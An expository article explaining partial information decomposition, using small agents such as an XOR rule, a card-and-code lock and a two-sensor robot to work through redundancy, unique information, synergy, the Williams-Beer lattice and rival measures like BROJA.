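# Partial information decomposition as a way to explain how an agent's inputs combine into its behaviour

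## How information theory describes a decision

Partial information decomposition is a method in information theory for working out how several variables, called sources, together inform an observer about another variable, called the target. The sources and target can be any random variables. In neuroscience, for example, the sources may be the responses of several neurons and the target the stimulus that evoked them. To study an agent, a researcher can take its inputs as the sources and its action as the target. The method then splits the information that the sources carry about the target into parts. With two sources, an observer may get some of that information from either source, some from only one of them, and some only by having both. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced the method, and researchers have since applied it to neurons,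 gene regulation, labour markets and artificial neural networks.

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, uses letters to explain the two less familiar cases, synergy and redundancy. In the synergy example, one envelope contains an encrypted message and another contains the instructions for decrypting it. Neither envelope alone gives the recipient any of the message, but together they give all of it. In the redundancy example, both letters contain the same plain message, so the recipient can lose either one and miss nothing. Classical information theory has no quantity that measures synergy and redundancy separately, but it has several that come close, and the decomposition starts from them.

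### Entropy and mutual information

Here, an agent is a rule that gives each action a probability for every combination of inputs. A deterministic rule gives one action probability 1 and the rest 0. The description also needs the probability that the agent meets each combination of inputs. Multiplying this by the probability of each action given those inputs produces a table with the probability of every combination of inputs and action. Every number below comes from such a table. X₁ and X₂ stand for the inputs and A for the action.

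Claude Shannon, who founded the theory in 1948, measured the surprise of an outcome with probability p as log₂(1/p). A certain outcome has a surprise of 0, and one side of a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂(1/p(a))

An agent that turns left and right equally often has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. If it turns left three times in four, the entropy falls to ¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2 = 0.811 bits, because an observer can now guess left and usually be right. Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, also reads entropy as the number of yes/no questions that someone needs, on average, to find out what happened. For a fair die that would be 2.585 questions. (Strictly, the best set of questions about a single roll averages 2.67, and the figure approaches 2.585 only when the questions may cover many rolls at once.)

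Learning an input usually leaves less uncertainty about the action. Conditional entropy, H(A | X), is the uncertainty that remains on average, and mutual information is the amount that has gone:

I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A | X)

Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, give an example of two linked coins. Each coin is fair on its own, but the two match 80% of the time. If we treat one coin as an agent's input and the other as its action, the pair describes an agent that copies its input with some noise. The mutual information between input and action is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

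An agent that did the opposite of its input four times in five would also score 0.278 bits. Mutual information measures dependence of any kind, linear or not, so it does not show what form the dependence takes. It is zero only when the two variables are independent. Timme and Lapish make the same point about neurons. Knowing that two neurons share 0.05 bits is not enough to tell whether one excites or inhibits the other.

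With two inputs there is one more quantity to define. Conditional mutual information is what X₁ adds for an observer who already has X₂:

I(A; X₁ | X₂) = H(A | X₂) − H(A | X₁, X₂)

A lock opens only when a card and a code are both valid, and each is valid half the time, independently of the other. The lock therefore opens one time in four, so the entropy of its action is 0.811 bits. An observer who sees the code has no uncertainty about the action if the code is invalid and 1 bit if it is valid, which averages to 0.5 bits. Seeing the card as well removes that uncertainty, so the conditional mutual information between card and action, given the code, is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits. For an observer who has not seen the code, the card provides only 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, because seeing the card alone also leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty.

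The two figures add up to the total, 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits. By the chain rule of mutual information, what both inputs give together equals what one gives alone plus what the other adds to it.

### The XOR agent and the duplicate-input agent

Conditioning made the card more informative, but it can also make an input uninformative. Two very small agents, each with two binary inputs and a binary action, show the extremes.

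The XOR (exclusive-or) agent takes action 1 when its two inputs differ and action 0 when they agree. The inputs are independent fair bits. Given X₁ alone, both actions are still equally likely, so I(A; X₁) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the same is true of X₂. Together the inputs determine the action, so I(A; X₁, X₂) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The duplicate-input agent receives the same fair bit through both inputs and acts on it. Either input alone gives 1 bit of information about the action, and both together also give 1 bit, because the second input repeats the first.

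Conditional mutual information distinguishes the agents. Given X₂, the other input provides 1 bit of information about the decision in the XOR agent and 0 bits in the duplicate-input agent.

These numbers depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the rule. If the agent keeps the same XOR rule but X₂ equals 1 only one time in ten, the action usually matches X₁, and X₁ alone carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the action.

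### Co-information, and what a zero can hide

The obvious next step is to compare what an input gives alone with what it gives once the other input is there. The difference is the co-information:

I(A; X₁) − I(A; X₁ | X₂) = I(A; X₁) + I(A; X₂) − I(A; X₁, X₂)

The difference is 0 − 1 = −1 bit for the XOR agent and 1 − 0 = +1 bit for the duplicate-input agent. A negative value therefore points to synergy and a positive one to redundancy. Many papers, including Williams and Beer's, call this quantity interaction information and subtract in the opposite order, so a reader has to check the sign convention before comparing results.

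Neuroscientists have widely used co-information to measure synergy. It works when an agent is all synergy or all redundancy, but it fails on mixtures of the two. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) gives an example that combines the two small systems above. An equivalent agent would be a vehicle whose action has two parts, a direction (left or right) and a speed (slow or fast). Both inputs carry the same direction bit. Each input also carries a private bit, and the speed is the XOR of the two private bits.

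The vehicle's four actions are equally likely, so there are 2 bits to account for. Either input alone gives 1 bit, the direction, and nothing about the speed. Both together give 2 bits. The co-information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 because the vehicle has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, which cancel. A co-information of zero therefore does not show that the inputs neither overlap nor interact. Looking at the actions one at a time does not help either, because Griffith and Koch show that redundancy and synergy cancel for every outcome.

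With more than two inputs, the sign of the co-information no longer reliably distinguishes redundancy from synergy. *Partial Information Decomposition*, a documentation page for the information theory software library dit, gives two examples with three inputs. In the first, the inputs and the output are all copies of a single bit. In the second, the output is the parity of three independent bits, the three-input version of XOR. The co-information is +1 in both cases.

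### Three equations and four unknowns

The way out is to stop netting the two effects against each other and give each its own term. For two inputs there are four parts, the atoms of the decomposition: the redundancy R, the unique information U₁ that only X₁ supplies, the unique information U₂ that only X₂ supplies, and the synergy S. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, tie them to mutual information as follows:

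I(A; X₁) = R + U₁

I(A; X₂) = R + U₂

I(A; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Each input on its own provides the information about the decision that it shares with the other input, plus the information that only it has. Together, the two inputs provide the shared information, counted once, the information unique to each, and any synergistic information, which is available only from the two in combination.

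Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves R − S, which is the co-information. That is why the vehicle scored zero. Subtracting the second from the third shows that I(A; X₁ | X₂) equals U₁ + S. *Shared Information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2012) makes the same point. An analyst who "controls for" the second input to try to isolate the first one's contribution therefore removes the redundancy but adds the synergy. The XOR agent shows this most clearly, because conditioning attributes a whole bit to X₁ even though none of that bit is unique to X₁.

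The left-hand sides of the three equations can be calculated from the probability table. The right-hand sides contain four unknowns, which three equations are not enough to determine. Adding some amount t to both R and S in any solution, and subtracting t from both U₁ and U₂, gives new numbers that also satisfy the equations. In each of the first two equations, one +t cancels one −t, and in the third there are two of each.

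Requiring every part to be non-negative limits t. R can be at most the smaller of the two single-input figures. It must be at least zero and, since S = R − co-information, at least the co-information. The table applies these limits to the four agents so far, with all values in bits.

| Agent | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Co-information | Possible redundancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
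| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Duplicate input | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Vehicle (direction and speed) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Lock (card and code) | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | −0.189 | 0 to 0.311 |

For the XOR and duplicate-input agents, the range contains only one value, so the equations determine the answer if no part can be negative. For the vehicle, the natural reading puts R and S at 1 bit each, but the equations also allow no redundancy, no synergy and 1 bit of unique information from each input. That second reading would suit an agent that receives two independent bits and reports both. Such an agent has the same row in the table (1, 1, 2 and 0), so no calculation that uses only those mutual informations can tell the two agents apart.

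The lock is harder because the answer isn't intuitive. Each input alone gives 0.311 bits, and the synergy could be from 0.189 to 0.5 bits, depending on how much of that information is counted as shared. The lock's rule is the logical AND, for which Griffith and Koch give the same range of synergy and describe the exact decomposition as uncertain.

So every decomposition needs a definition, from outside the classical theory, of any one of the four parts. The equations then determine the other three. Williams and Beer defined redundancy, while Bertschinger and colleagues started from unique information. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus on which is best.

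The shortage of equations grows as inputs are added. Three inputs give 18 atoms but 7 equations, as *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) notes. For n inputs, there are 2ⁿ − 1 equations, one for each group of inputs. According to *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), the number of atoms is two less than the nth Dedekind number, a term in a very fast-growing sequence from combinatorics. Four inputs give 166 atoms but 15 equations.

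### Information and causes

Once a further definition is chosen, a decomposition shows which inputs carry information about the action, and in what combination. It describes what an observer could infer. Varley argues that information theory is fundamentally about inference under uncertainty, and that sending messages is a special case.

A decomposition computed from the probability table does not establish whether an input causes the action. The duplicate-input agent might read only X₁, read only X₂, or check both and act on 1 only when both are 1. Since the two inputs always agree, all these rules produce the same probability table, and therefore the same atoms under any definition that works from the table. Liardi and colleagues make the general point that different mechanisms can produce equivalent distributions, in which case statistics alone cannot distinguish the mechanisms. Finding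 out which rule the agent follows would require examining its internal workings, or setting one input by hand while leaving the other alone and watching whether the action changes.

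## Two obstacle sensors and three actions: the Williams and Beer decomposition

A small robot has one obstacle sensor on its left and one on its right, and the two never fire together. The robot goes straight if neither fires, turns right if the left one fires, and turns left if the right one fires. The three cases are equally likely. Williams and Beer used this distribution as their worked example in 2010, but with abstract variables instead of a robot's sensors and actions.

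Three equally likely actions have an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, and the two sensors together remove all of it. Each sensor fires a third of the time, which leaves no doubt about the action. It is silent the other two thirds, which leaves two equally likely actions, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits, so each sensor carries 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits about the action. The three equations for two inputs allow a redundancy anywhere between 0.252 and 0.918 bits. Williams and Beer arrived at a value in that range by comparing the sensors one action at a time.

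### Specific information

Williams and Beer considered each action separately because mutual information is an average, and two inputs can carry the same average amount while being informative about different actions. In the robot's case, an observer can always tell from the left sensor whether the robot is turning right, but not whether it is turning left. The reverse is true for the right sensor.

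Specific information is the amount an input X carries about one particular action a:

I(A = a; X) = Σₓ p(x | a) [log₂(1/p(a)) − log₂(1/p(a | x))]

The first logarithm measures how surprising the action is to someone who has not seen the input, and the second measures how surprising it is to someone who has. The weight p(x | a) is how often reading x occurs when the action is a. Averaging the result over all actions gives the ordinary mutual information.

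A right turn has a probability of one third and so a surprise of 1.585 bits. The left sensor always fires when the robot turns right, and seeing it fire makes the turn certain, so the surprise drops to 0. The left sensor's specific information about a right turn is therefore 1.585 bits. The right sensor never fires during a right turn. Its silence rules out a left turn but leaves two equally likely actions, so the surprise drops only to 1 bit and the right sensor's specific information is 0.585 bits. The same calculation applies to the other two actions.

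| Action | Left sensor | Right sensor | Smaller of the two | Both sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 1.585 |
| Turn right | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 1.585 |
| Turn left | 0.585 | 1.585 | 0.585 | 1.585 |
| Average | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.585 | 1.585 |

Other authors call this quantity specific surprise and use "specific information" for the fall in the entropy of the action when an observer sees one particular reading. That second quantity can be negative. In the lock with the card and the code, seeing that the card is valid raises the entropy of the action from 0.811 bits to 1 bit, so the value for a valid card is −0.189 bits. The quantity in the formula above is never negative, and much of what follows depends on this property. Williams and Beer cite a 1999 proof by DeWeese and Meister that no other kind of specific information has it.

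### The minimum for each action

Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the smallest specific information that any source gives about each action, averaged over the actions:

I_min = Σₐ p(a) minᵢ I(A = a; Xᵢ)

For the robot, the minimum is 0.585 bits in every row of the table, so I_min is 0.585 bits, or log₂ 3 − log₂ 2. Williams and Beer interpret this as narrowing three equally likely actions to two, which an observer can do with either sensor. From the equations, each sensor has 0.918 − 0.585 = 0.333 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 1.585 − 0.585 − 0.333 − 0.333 = 0.333 bits.

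It matters that the minimum comes before the averaging. Someone who took the smaller of the two mutual informations instead would get a redundancy of 0.918 bits, no unique information and 0.667 bits of synergy. The two sensors would then look interchangeable, even though only the left one can confirm a right turn. (The documentation of dit lists this simpler formula as a redundancy measure in its own right and describes it as crude.)

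Since I_min is an average over actions, all four atoms can also be split up by action.

| Action | Redundancy | Unique to left sensor | Unique to right sensor | Synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 0.585 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn right | 0.585 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn left | 0.585 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

No single decision involves all the kinds of information that appear in the averages. When the robot goes straight, one bit is available only from both sensors together, because an observer has to see that neither detects an obstacle. When it turns, there is no synergy, and the sensor on the side of the obstacle provides one bit that the other does not. An explanation of a right turn should therefore use the second row of the table rather than the averages in the last row, which would be misleading.

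Splitting the atoms by action also shows how I_min behaves in general. For any one action, only the more informative of two inputs can have unique information, because I_min counts all of the other input's information as redundant. The synergy is the information that both inputs together provide beyond what the more informative one provides alone.

The top row also shows a reason to be cautious about I_min. If the left sensor detects nothing, a right turn is ruled out, and if the right sensor detects nothing, a left turn is ruled out. These are different facts, but I_min counts them as shared information because each provides 0.585 bits. Critics soon objected that the measure compares amounts of information rather than content.

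Williams and Beer also used the example to show that the decomposition depends on which variable is the target. If the left sensor is the target and the action and the right sensor are the sources, the synergy is zero, because the action alone determines the left sensor's reading. The redundancy is 0.252 bits, and the action has 0.667 bits of unique information. The co-information is 0.252 bits for either target because it is symmetric in the three variables, but the atoms differ. A decomposition of what the inputs reveal about an action therefore does not also describe what the action reveals about the inputs.

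### The lock as an AND rule

For the lock, whose card and code are each valid half the time, the equations left the redundancy anywhere between 0 and 0.311 bits.

The lock opens with probability one quarter, so opening has a surprise of 2 bits. The card is always valid when the lock opens, and seeing a valid card reduces the surprise to 1 bit, so the card's specific information about opening is 1 bit. When the lock stays closed, the card may be invalid or valid, so its specific information is an average over the two cases. Two times in three the card is invalid, which makes the outcome certain and removes the whole surprise of 0.415 bits. One time in three the card is valid and the lock stays closed because the code is wrong. Seeing the valid card then raises the surprise from 0.415 bits to 1 bit, so the information in this case is −0.585 bits. The weighted average gives the card 0.082 bits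 of specific information about the lock staying closed.

The two inputs have identical figures for the code, so I_min equals the information either one carries, ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082 = 0.311 bits. This is the largest redundancy permitted. It leaves no unique information and 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits of synergy.

Two independent inputs can share information about an output because of the rule that combines them, as *Information theoretic analysis of computational models*, a 2021 guide to using these measures on model agents, explains. With AND, a false value on either input is enough to conclude that the output is false. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) named this kind of overlap mechanistic redundancy, to distinguish it from source redundancy, which is already present in the correlation between the inputs. That paper's own measure, which uses a geometric construction, also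 gives 0.311 bits for AND.

The AND rule illustrates an advantage of the decomposition. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) compared several measures on logic gates and found that, for AND, interaction information indicates only synergy, while the decomposition finds both synergy and redundancy. But the amount of synergy depends on the definition. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) gives 0.311 bits, because it counts only what an observer could learn about the output from a message that reveals nothing about either input individually (for this rule, whether the two inputs match).

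### Three axioms

I_min is one formula, and it is natural to ask what any measure of redundancy ought to satisfy. Three conditions go by the name of the Williams and Beer axioms. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, note that the 2010 paper discusses them only as properties and that they appear as explicit axioms in another text by the same pair. With I∩ for a redundancy measure that is still to be chosen, they are:

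- Symmetry: the order in which the sources are listed makes no difference.
- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target, I∩(X₁; A) = I(A; X₁).
- Monotonicity: adding a source never increases the redundancy, I∩(X₁, …, Xₖ; A) ≤ I∩(X₁, …, Xₖ₋₁; A). The two sides are equal if the added source includes everything in one of the sources already there.

Redundancy is modelled on the overlap of sets. An overlap does not depend on the order of the sets, a set overlaps completely with itself, and adding another set can only shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged. Self-redundancy is the condition that connects these properties to Shannon's theory.

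Together, the second and third conditions cap the redundancy at the amount of information the least informative source carries, which is zero for the XOR agent. They also ensure that redundancy is never negative, and Liardi and colleagues set out the argument. If we add a broken sensor that always gives the same reading, every working sensor trivially includes all the information it carries, so the redundancy of the whole group equals the broken sensor's information, which is zero. Adding a source cannot raise the redundancy, so it was at least zero before. *On extractable shared information* (2017) points out that the conditions also imply that processing each source separately never increases redundancy. If an engineer replaces a sensor's distance reading with a plain "obstacle or no obstacle", the overlap with the other sensor can shrink but not grow.

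Many measures besides I_min satisfy the axioms, and the axioms do not guarantee that the other atoms are nonnegative. Finn and Lizier call nonnegativity an additional, implicit axiom. In *Bits and pieces*, Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2021) derive symmetry, self-redundancy and the equality clause of the third condition from the idea that atoms are parts of larger amounts of information, but they reject that condition's inequality, which says that adding a source can never raise the total.

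### The redundancy lattice

The ways in which information can be available are easy to list for two inputs but harder to list for three, because pairs of inputs then count as sources too. For example, some information may be available either from input 1 alone or from inputs 2 and 3 together. Williams and Beer use the monotonicity condition to get a complete list.

Williams and Beer write a group of inputs in braces, so {12} means inputs 1 and 2 together, and {1}{2} means the information that an observer can get from either input 1 or input 2. Two inputs form three groups, {1}, {2} and {12}, and there are seven ways to pick one or more of these. Some picks duplicate others. For example, the redundancy of {1}{12} is just the information in input 1, because anything available from {1} is also available from {12}. Leaving out every pick in which one group contains another reduces the seven to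 the four atoms from before: {1}{2}, {1}, {2} and {12}. Three inputs form seven groups and 127 possible picks, of which 18 remain after the same step.

The remaining picks can be ordered. One pick is below another if every group in the higher pick contains some group in the lower one. Information available from every group in the lower pick is then also available from every group in the higher one, so redundancy never decreases from a lower pick to a higher one. For two inputs, {1}{2} is at the bottom, {1} and {2} are side by side above it, and {12} is at the top. This ordering is called the redundancy lattice, and for three inputs it has seven levels.

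| Level | Atoms | Where an observer can get the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 (top) | {123} | Only from all three inputs together |
| 6 | {12}, {13}, {23} | From one particular pair |
| 5 | {12}{13}, {12}{23}, {13}{23} | From either of two pairs, but from no single input |
| 4 | {12}{13}{23} | From any pair, but from no single input |
| 4 | {1}, {2}, {3} | From one input, but not from the other two, even together |
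| 3 | {1}{23}, {2}{13}, {3}{12} | From one input, or from the other two together |
| 2 | {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {2}{3} | From either of two inputs, but not from the third |
| 1 (bottom) | {1}{2}{3} | From any input |

The mixed atoms on levels 3 to 5 have no counterpart with two inputs. For example, {1}{23} applies when a robot carries out a one-bit command that arrives in plain form through input 1 and encrypted through input 2, with the key arriving through input 3. Neither input 2 nor input 3 alone carries any information about the action, but together they carry the whole bit, as does input 1. The bit is therefore redundant between input 1 and the synergistic combination of inputs 2 and 3. An analyst who measured the inputs one at a time would attribute all the information to input 1, and could not explain why an observer without access to input 1 can still work out every action. The atom {12}{13}{23}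 is like a safe that any two of three keyholders can open.

This is why Williams and Beer describe atoms in general as redundancies between synergies. Unique information is the limiting case, where the list contains a single group of one input.

### Subtracting from the bottom up

A redundancy measure puts a number on each position in the lattice, but these numbers are cumulative. The information that input 1 carries includes what it shares with input 2. To find an atom, one takes the number at its position and subtracts all the atoms that lie below:

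atom(α) = I∩(α) − Σ atom(β), over all β below α

At the bottom of the robot's lattice, {1}{2} has 0.585 bits and no atoms below it to subtract. The cumulative value at {1} is 0.918 bits, and subtracting 0.585 leaves 0.333. The calculation for {2} is the same. The cumulative value at {12} is 1.585 bits, and subtracting the three atoms below it leaves 0.333.

Mathematicians call this procedure Möbius inversion. Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024), in *The Fast Möbius Transform*, explain it as a derivative for ordered sets. On the whole numbers, it is the ordinary subtraction that recovers each month's rainfall from a running total for the year. A lattice branches, so there the subtraction needs some care to avoid removing the same thing twice. For the mixed atom {1}{23} it comes to

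atom({1}{23}) = I∩({1}{23}) − I∩({1}{2}) − I∩({1}{3}) + I∩({1}{2}{3})

We add the last term back because both terms before it contain the information available from all three inputs. For the robot with the encrypted command, the sum is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 bit. At the next position up, {1}, the cumulative value is also 1 bit, so subtracting the mixed atom leaves no unique information for input 1.

The lattice also supplies the missing equations. With three inputs, seven of the 18 positions consist of a single group, and by self-redundancy their values are ordinary mutual informations. A redundancy measure supplies the other eleven values. There is then one equation for each atom, and, as Gutknecht and colleagues stress, a unique solution exists whatever values the measure supplies. The inversion therefore cannot show that a redundancy measure was a bad choice.

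### Why negative atoms were unwelcome

Williams and Beer put "nonnegative" in their title because they were reacting to interaction information, which can be negative. They saw no sense in which one variable could provide negative information about another, and they thought this oddity had kept people from using the measure. They also used the lattice to explain what goes wrong with three inputs. Interaction information then adds the top and bottom atoms of the lattice, {123} and {1}{2}{3}, subtracts the six atoms on levels 3 and 5, and subtracts {12}{13}{23} twice. Because the top and bottom atoms have the same sign, three copies of one bit and a three-way parity both score +1.

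Because the atoms cannot be negative, each can be read as a share of the total. If one were negative, the others would add up to more than 100%. Of the robot's 1.585 bits, 37% is redundant, each sensor uniquely provides 21%, and the remaining 21% is synergistic.

Williams and Beer's proof that I_min gives no negative terms starts from the fact that an observer who sees more inputs never has less specific information about any action. If one position lies below another, each group in the higher position contains some group from the lower one, so it carries at least as much information about the action as that smaller group does. The minimum at the lower position therefore cannot exceed the minimum at the higher one. For each action, the subtraction reduces to the minimum at a position minus the largest minimum among the positions directly beneath it, so the result cannot be negative. When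 the robot goes straight, for instance, the synergy is 1.585 − 0.585 = 1 bit.

Only three of the 19 measures compared by Liardi and colleagues guarantee non-negative atoms for three or more sources, and I_min is one of them. Eight others produce negative atoms, and the remaining eight have no full version for three sources. Liardi and colleagues consider the guarantee essential if atoms are amounts that someone could transmit or use, but a negative value has a natural meaning if atoms describe changes in belief. In the lock example, when the card is valid but the lock stays closed, the card makes that outcome less expected by 0.585 bits. I_min averages over such cases, so the negative values disappear, whereas a pointwise decomposition keeps them because it treats each combination of inputs and action separately.

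### How quickly the atoms multiply

The number of atoms grows from 4 for two inputs to 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. In 2010, Williams and Beer gave a figure for eight inputs, more than 5 × 10²², and noted that the number for nine was unknown. Two groups independently found it in 2023, and it is about 2.86 × 10⁴¹. For ten inputs there is still only an estimate, about 8.9 × 10⁷⁸, from *Statistical Estimation of higher Dedekind Numbers* (Fihman, Van Hirtum and Plessl, 2026).

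Computation becomes infeasible long before that. Jansma and colleagues report that the standard software, dit, was practical only up to three inputs. They found a formula for the coefficients of the Möbius inversion, and a program can calculate these coefficients once and reuse them. Calculating them for five inputs took less than an hour on a laptop, and they fit into 400 kilobytes because nearly all are zero. For six inputs, they would need more than 400 gigabytes.

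Even when the calculation is feasible, researchers still have to interpret the result. Jansma and colleagues decomposed the information that five frequency bands of the brain's electrical activity provide about the brain's large-scale organisation. Computing all 7,579 atoms took under a minute. They then picked out 27 atoms that stood out from a null model, without correcting for multiple comparisons, and mostly discussed which bands tended to appear alone and which in groups.

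An agent with a camera has thousands of inputs, so a full decomposition over individual inputs is infeasible. Williams and Beer suggested a partial remedy, which is to work down from the top of the lattice and stop wherever I_min reaches zero, because everything below that position is also zero. Another partial remedy is Jansma and colleagues' formula for the topmost synergy alone, which has one term for each subset of the inputs, or 1,024 terms for ten inputs.

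The more drastic remedy is to merge the inputs into two or three large sources, such as everything the agent sees and everything it remembers. This makes the calculation possible, but it hides how the inputs within a group combine. If an analyst merges the two inputs of the XOR agent into one source and compares it with an irrelevant third input, the whole bit becomes unique information, and the synergy between the two inputs disappears from the result.

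## An action that reports both inputs: the two-bit copy and rival measures

In the two-bit copy, a robot steers left or right according to one sensor and drives slowly or fast according to another. The two sensors are independent fair bits, and the robot's joint action, such as "left and slow", copies both of them. This machine is much simpler than the vehicle whose speed depends on the XOR of two private bits, but it has the same mutual informations. It provided the first serious objection to I_min, and researchers still disagree about the right way to decompose it.

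### What I_min gives for the copying robot

The four joint actions are equally likely, so each has a surprise of 2 bits. Suppose the robot goes left slowly. Someone who sees the steering sensor knows that the action was either left and slow or left and fast, so the surprise falls to 1 bit. Someone who sees the speed sensor knows that it was either left and slow or right and slow, so the surprise again falls to 1 bit. Each sensor therefore has 1 bit of specific information about this action, and the same holds for the other three:

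I_min = 4 × ¼ × min(1, 1) = 1 bit

Each sensor carries 1 bit in total, so neither has any unique information, and the synergy is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

This is an odd description of the robot, because it implies that the steering sensor provides no information that the speed sensor doesn't, even though the sensors are independent and control different things. I_min also gives the XOR vehicle the same four values, so it cannot distinguish the two agents.

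Harder, Salge and Polani raised this objection in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*. They argued that I_min compares how far each input moves an observer's beliefs, but not in which direction. Before seeing either sensor, the observer gives each action a probability of ¼. The steering sensor moves all the probability onto the two left actions, and the speed sensor moves it all onto the two slow actions.

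They also varied the correlation between the two inputs. If the sensors always agree, the second repeats the first, so 1 bit of redundancy is clearly right. The redundancy should shrink as the sensors become less correlated, but I_min stays at 1 bit even when they are independent. For two sensors that match 80% of the time, like the linked coins, I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 0.722 bits of synergy.

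The error matters when the target is an agent's next internal state. One of the examples from Harder and colleagues amounts to a memory with two cells. At each step the first cell keeps its bit, and the second copies the bit the agent has just observed. The next memory is therefore again a copy of two independent bits, the old first cell and the new observation. With the observation and the current memory as sources and the next memory as target, I_min gives the observation no unique information. It counts everything the observation adds to the current memory as synergy, which wrongly implies that the observation's effect depends on what the memory already held.

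### The identity property

Harder and colleagues proposed a fourth axiom to rule out such results. It covers the case where the target is simply the pair of sources:

I∩(X₁, X₂; (X₁, X₂)) = I(X₁; X₂)

Under the identity property, if an agent's action copies both inputs, their redundancy equals the information they carry about each other. For the copying robot, this redundancy is zero. The equations then give each sensor 1 − 0 = 1 bit of unique information and leave 2 − 0 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits of synergy. For the sensors that match 80% of the time, the redundancy is 0.278 bits, each sensor has 0.722 bits of unique information, and there is again no synergy.

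Their own measure satisfies the property by checking whether one input can reproduce the beliefs that the other produces. When the steering sensor reads "left", the resulting belief gives the two left actions probability ½ each. The measure finds the closest match to this belief among all mixtures of the beliefs that the speed sensor can produce. Every such mixture makes left and right equally likely, and the closest one is the belief held before either sensor is read, which gives each action probability ¼. The speed sensor therefore cannot reproduce any of what the steering sensor reveals, and the redundancy is zero.

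When Harder and colleagues compared their measure with I_min on random distributions, I_min usually gave the larger redundancy, and the gap grew with the number of values the target could take. This is a reason for caution when measuring redundancy in agents with many possible actions.

### Redundancy from the sources and redundancy from the rule

The identity property allows independent inputs to be redundant. Harder and colleagues rejected Griffith's earlier view that they never can be. They recognised both source redundancy, which comes from correlation between inputs, and mechanistic redundancy, which a rule such as AND can create even when the inputs are independent.

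In the lock, for example, an observer who sees only one input, whichever it is, concludes either that the lock will certainly stay closed or that it is as likely to open as not. Each input can therefore reproduce everything the other reveals about the lock, so their measure counts the full 0.311 bits as redundant, even though knowing that the card is valid does not help predict the code.

Two dice with faces numbered 0 to 5 show how redundancy depends on the rule that combines the inputs. The output is α times the first die plus the second. With α = 1, the output is the ordinary sum, and a low roll on either die makes a high total less likely, so the dice share some information about the output. With α = 6, each total from 0 to 35 comes from a single pair of rolls, so the output is equivalent to a copy of both dice. If the dice are independent, the redundancy falls steadily as α goes from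 1 to 6, where it reaches zero. If the dice always show the same face, the redundancy is about 2.58 bits for every α, which is all the information in the output.

Between these extremes, Harder and colleagues had no rigorous way to say how much redundancy came from each origin. Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach*, describe mechanistic redundancy as the less intuitive kind but note that it arises in all the measures most widely accepted at the time.

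The two ideas are hard to reconcile. If the lock also displayed both readings, its output would copy both inputs, so under the identity property the redundancy would drop from 0.311 bits to zero, even though the display only adds detail. In *Shared Information*, Bertschinger and colleagues constructed a case where the redundancy measured by I_min also falls, from 0.459 to 0.333 bits, when the target gains a second part.

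### Unique information as an advantage in a bet

Harder and colleagues started from a case where the right answer seemed obvious. In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger and colleagues instead asked what someone could do with unique information. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains the idea with a character called Alice, who must be able to prove that her variable contains information the other variable lacks.

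Suppose Alice sees only X₁, Bob sees only X₂, and both are offered the same bet on the agent's action. Each picks from the same list of options, and the reward depends on the option picked and the agent's action. X₁ has unique information if, for some set of options and rewards, Alice's best strategy has a higher expected reward than Bob's.

If a correct guess about the copying robot's direction pays 1, Alice, who sees the steering sensor, always wins and Bob wins half the time. A bet on the speed favours Bob in the same way, so both sensors have unique information. No bet on the lock favours either of them, because the card and the code have the same statistical relation to it.

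Alice's expected winnings can be calculated from the joint probabilities of the action and X₁, and Bob's from those of the action and X₂. How often their readings coincide makes no difference, because they play separately. Whether an input has unique information therefore depends only on these two sets of probabilities. The bets show when unique information is zero, but they don't give the amount when it isn't. Bertschinger and colleagues assume that the amount also depends only on the same probabilities, which they present as a reasonable expectation and do not prove.

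The number comes from comparing the real distribution P with every alternative distribution Q that has the same two source-target tables. By assumption, the unique information is the same in all of them. In each one, the conditional mutual information between A and X₁, given X₂, is the unique information plus the synergy. Since synergy cannot be negative, the unique information cannot exceed the smallest of these values. The BROJA measure, named after the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, sets it equal to that smallest value:

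U₁ = min I_Q(A; X₁ | X₂)

where the minimum runs over all Q with Q(a, x₁) = P(a, x₁) and Q(a, x₂) = P(a, x₂) for every action and reading. The three equations then give the other atoms. Griffith and Koch arrived at an equivalent definition.

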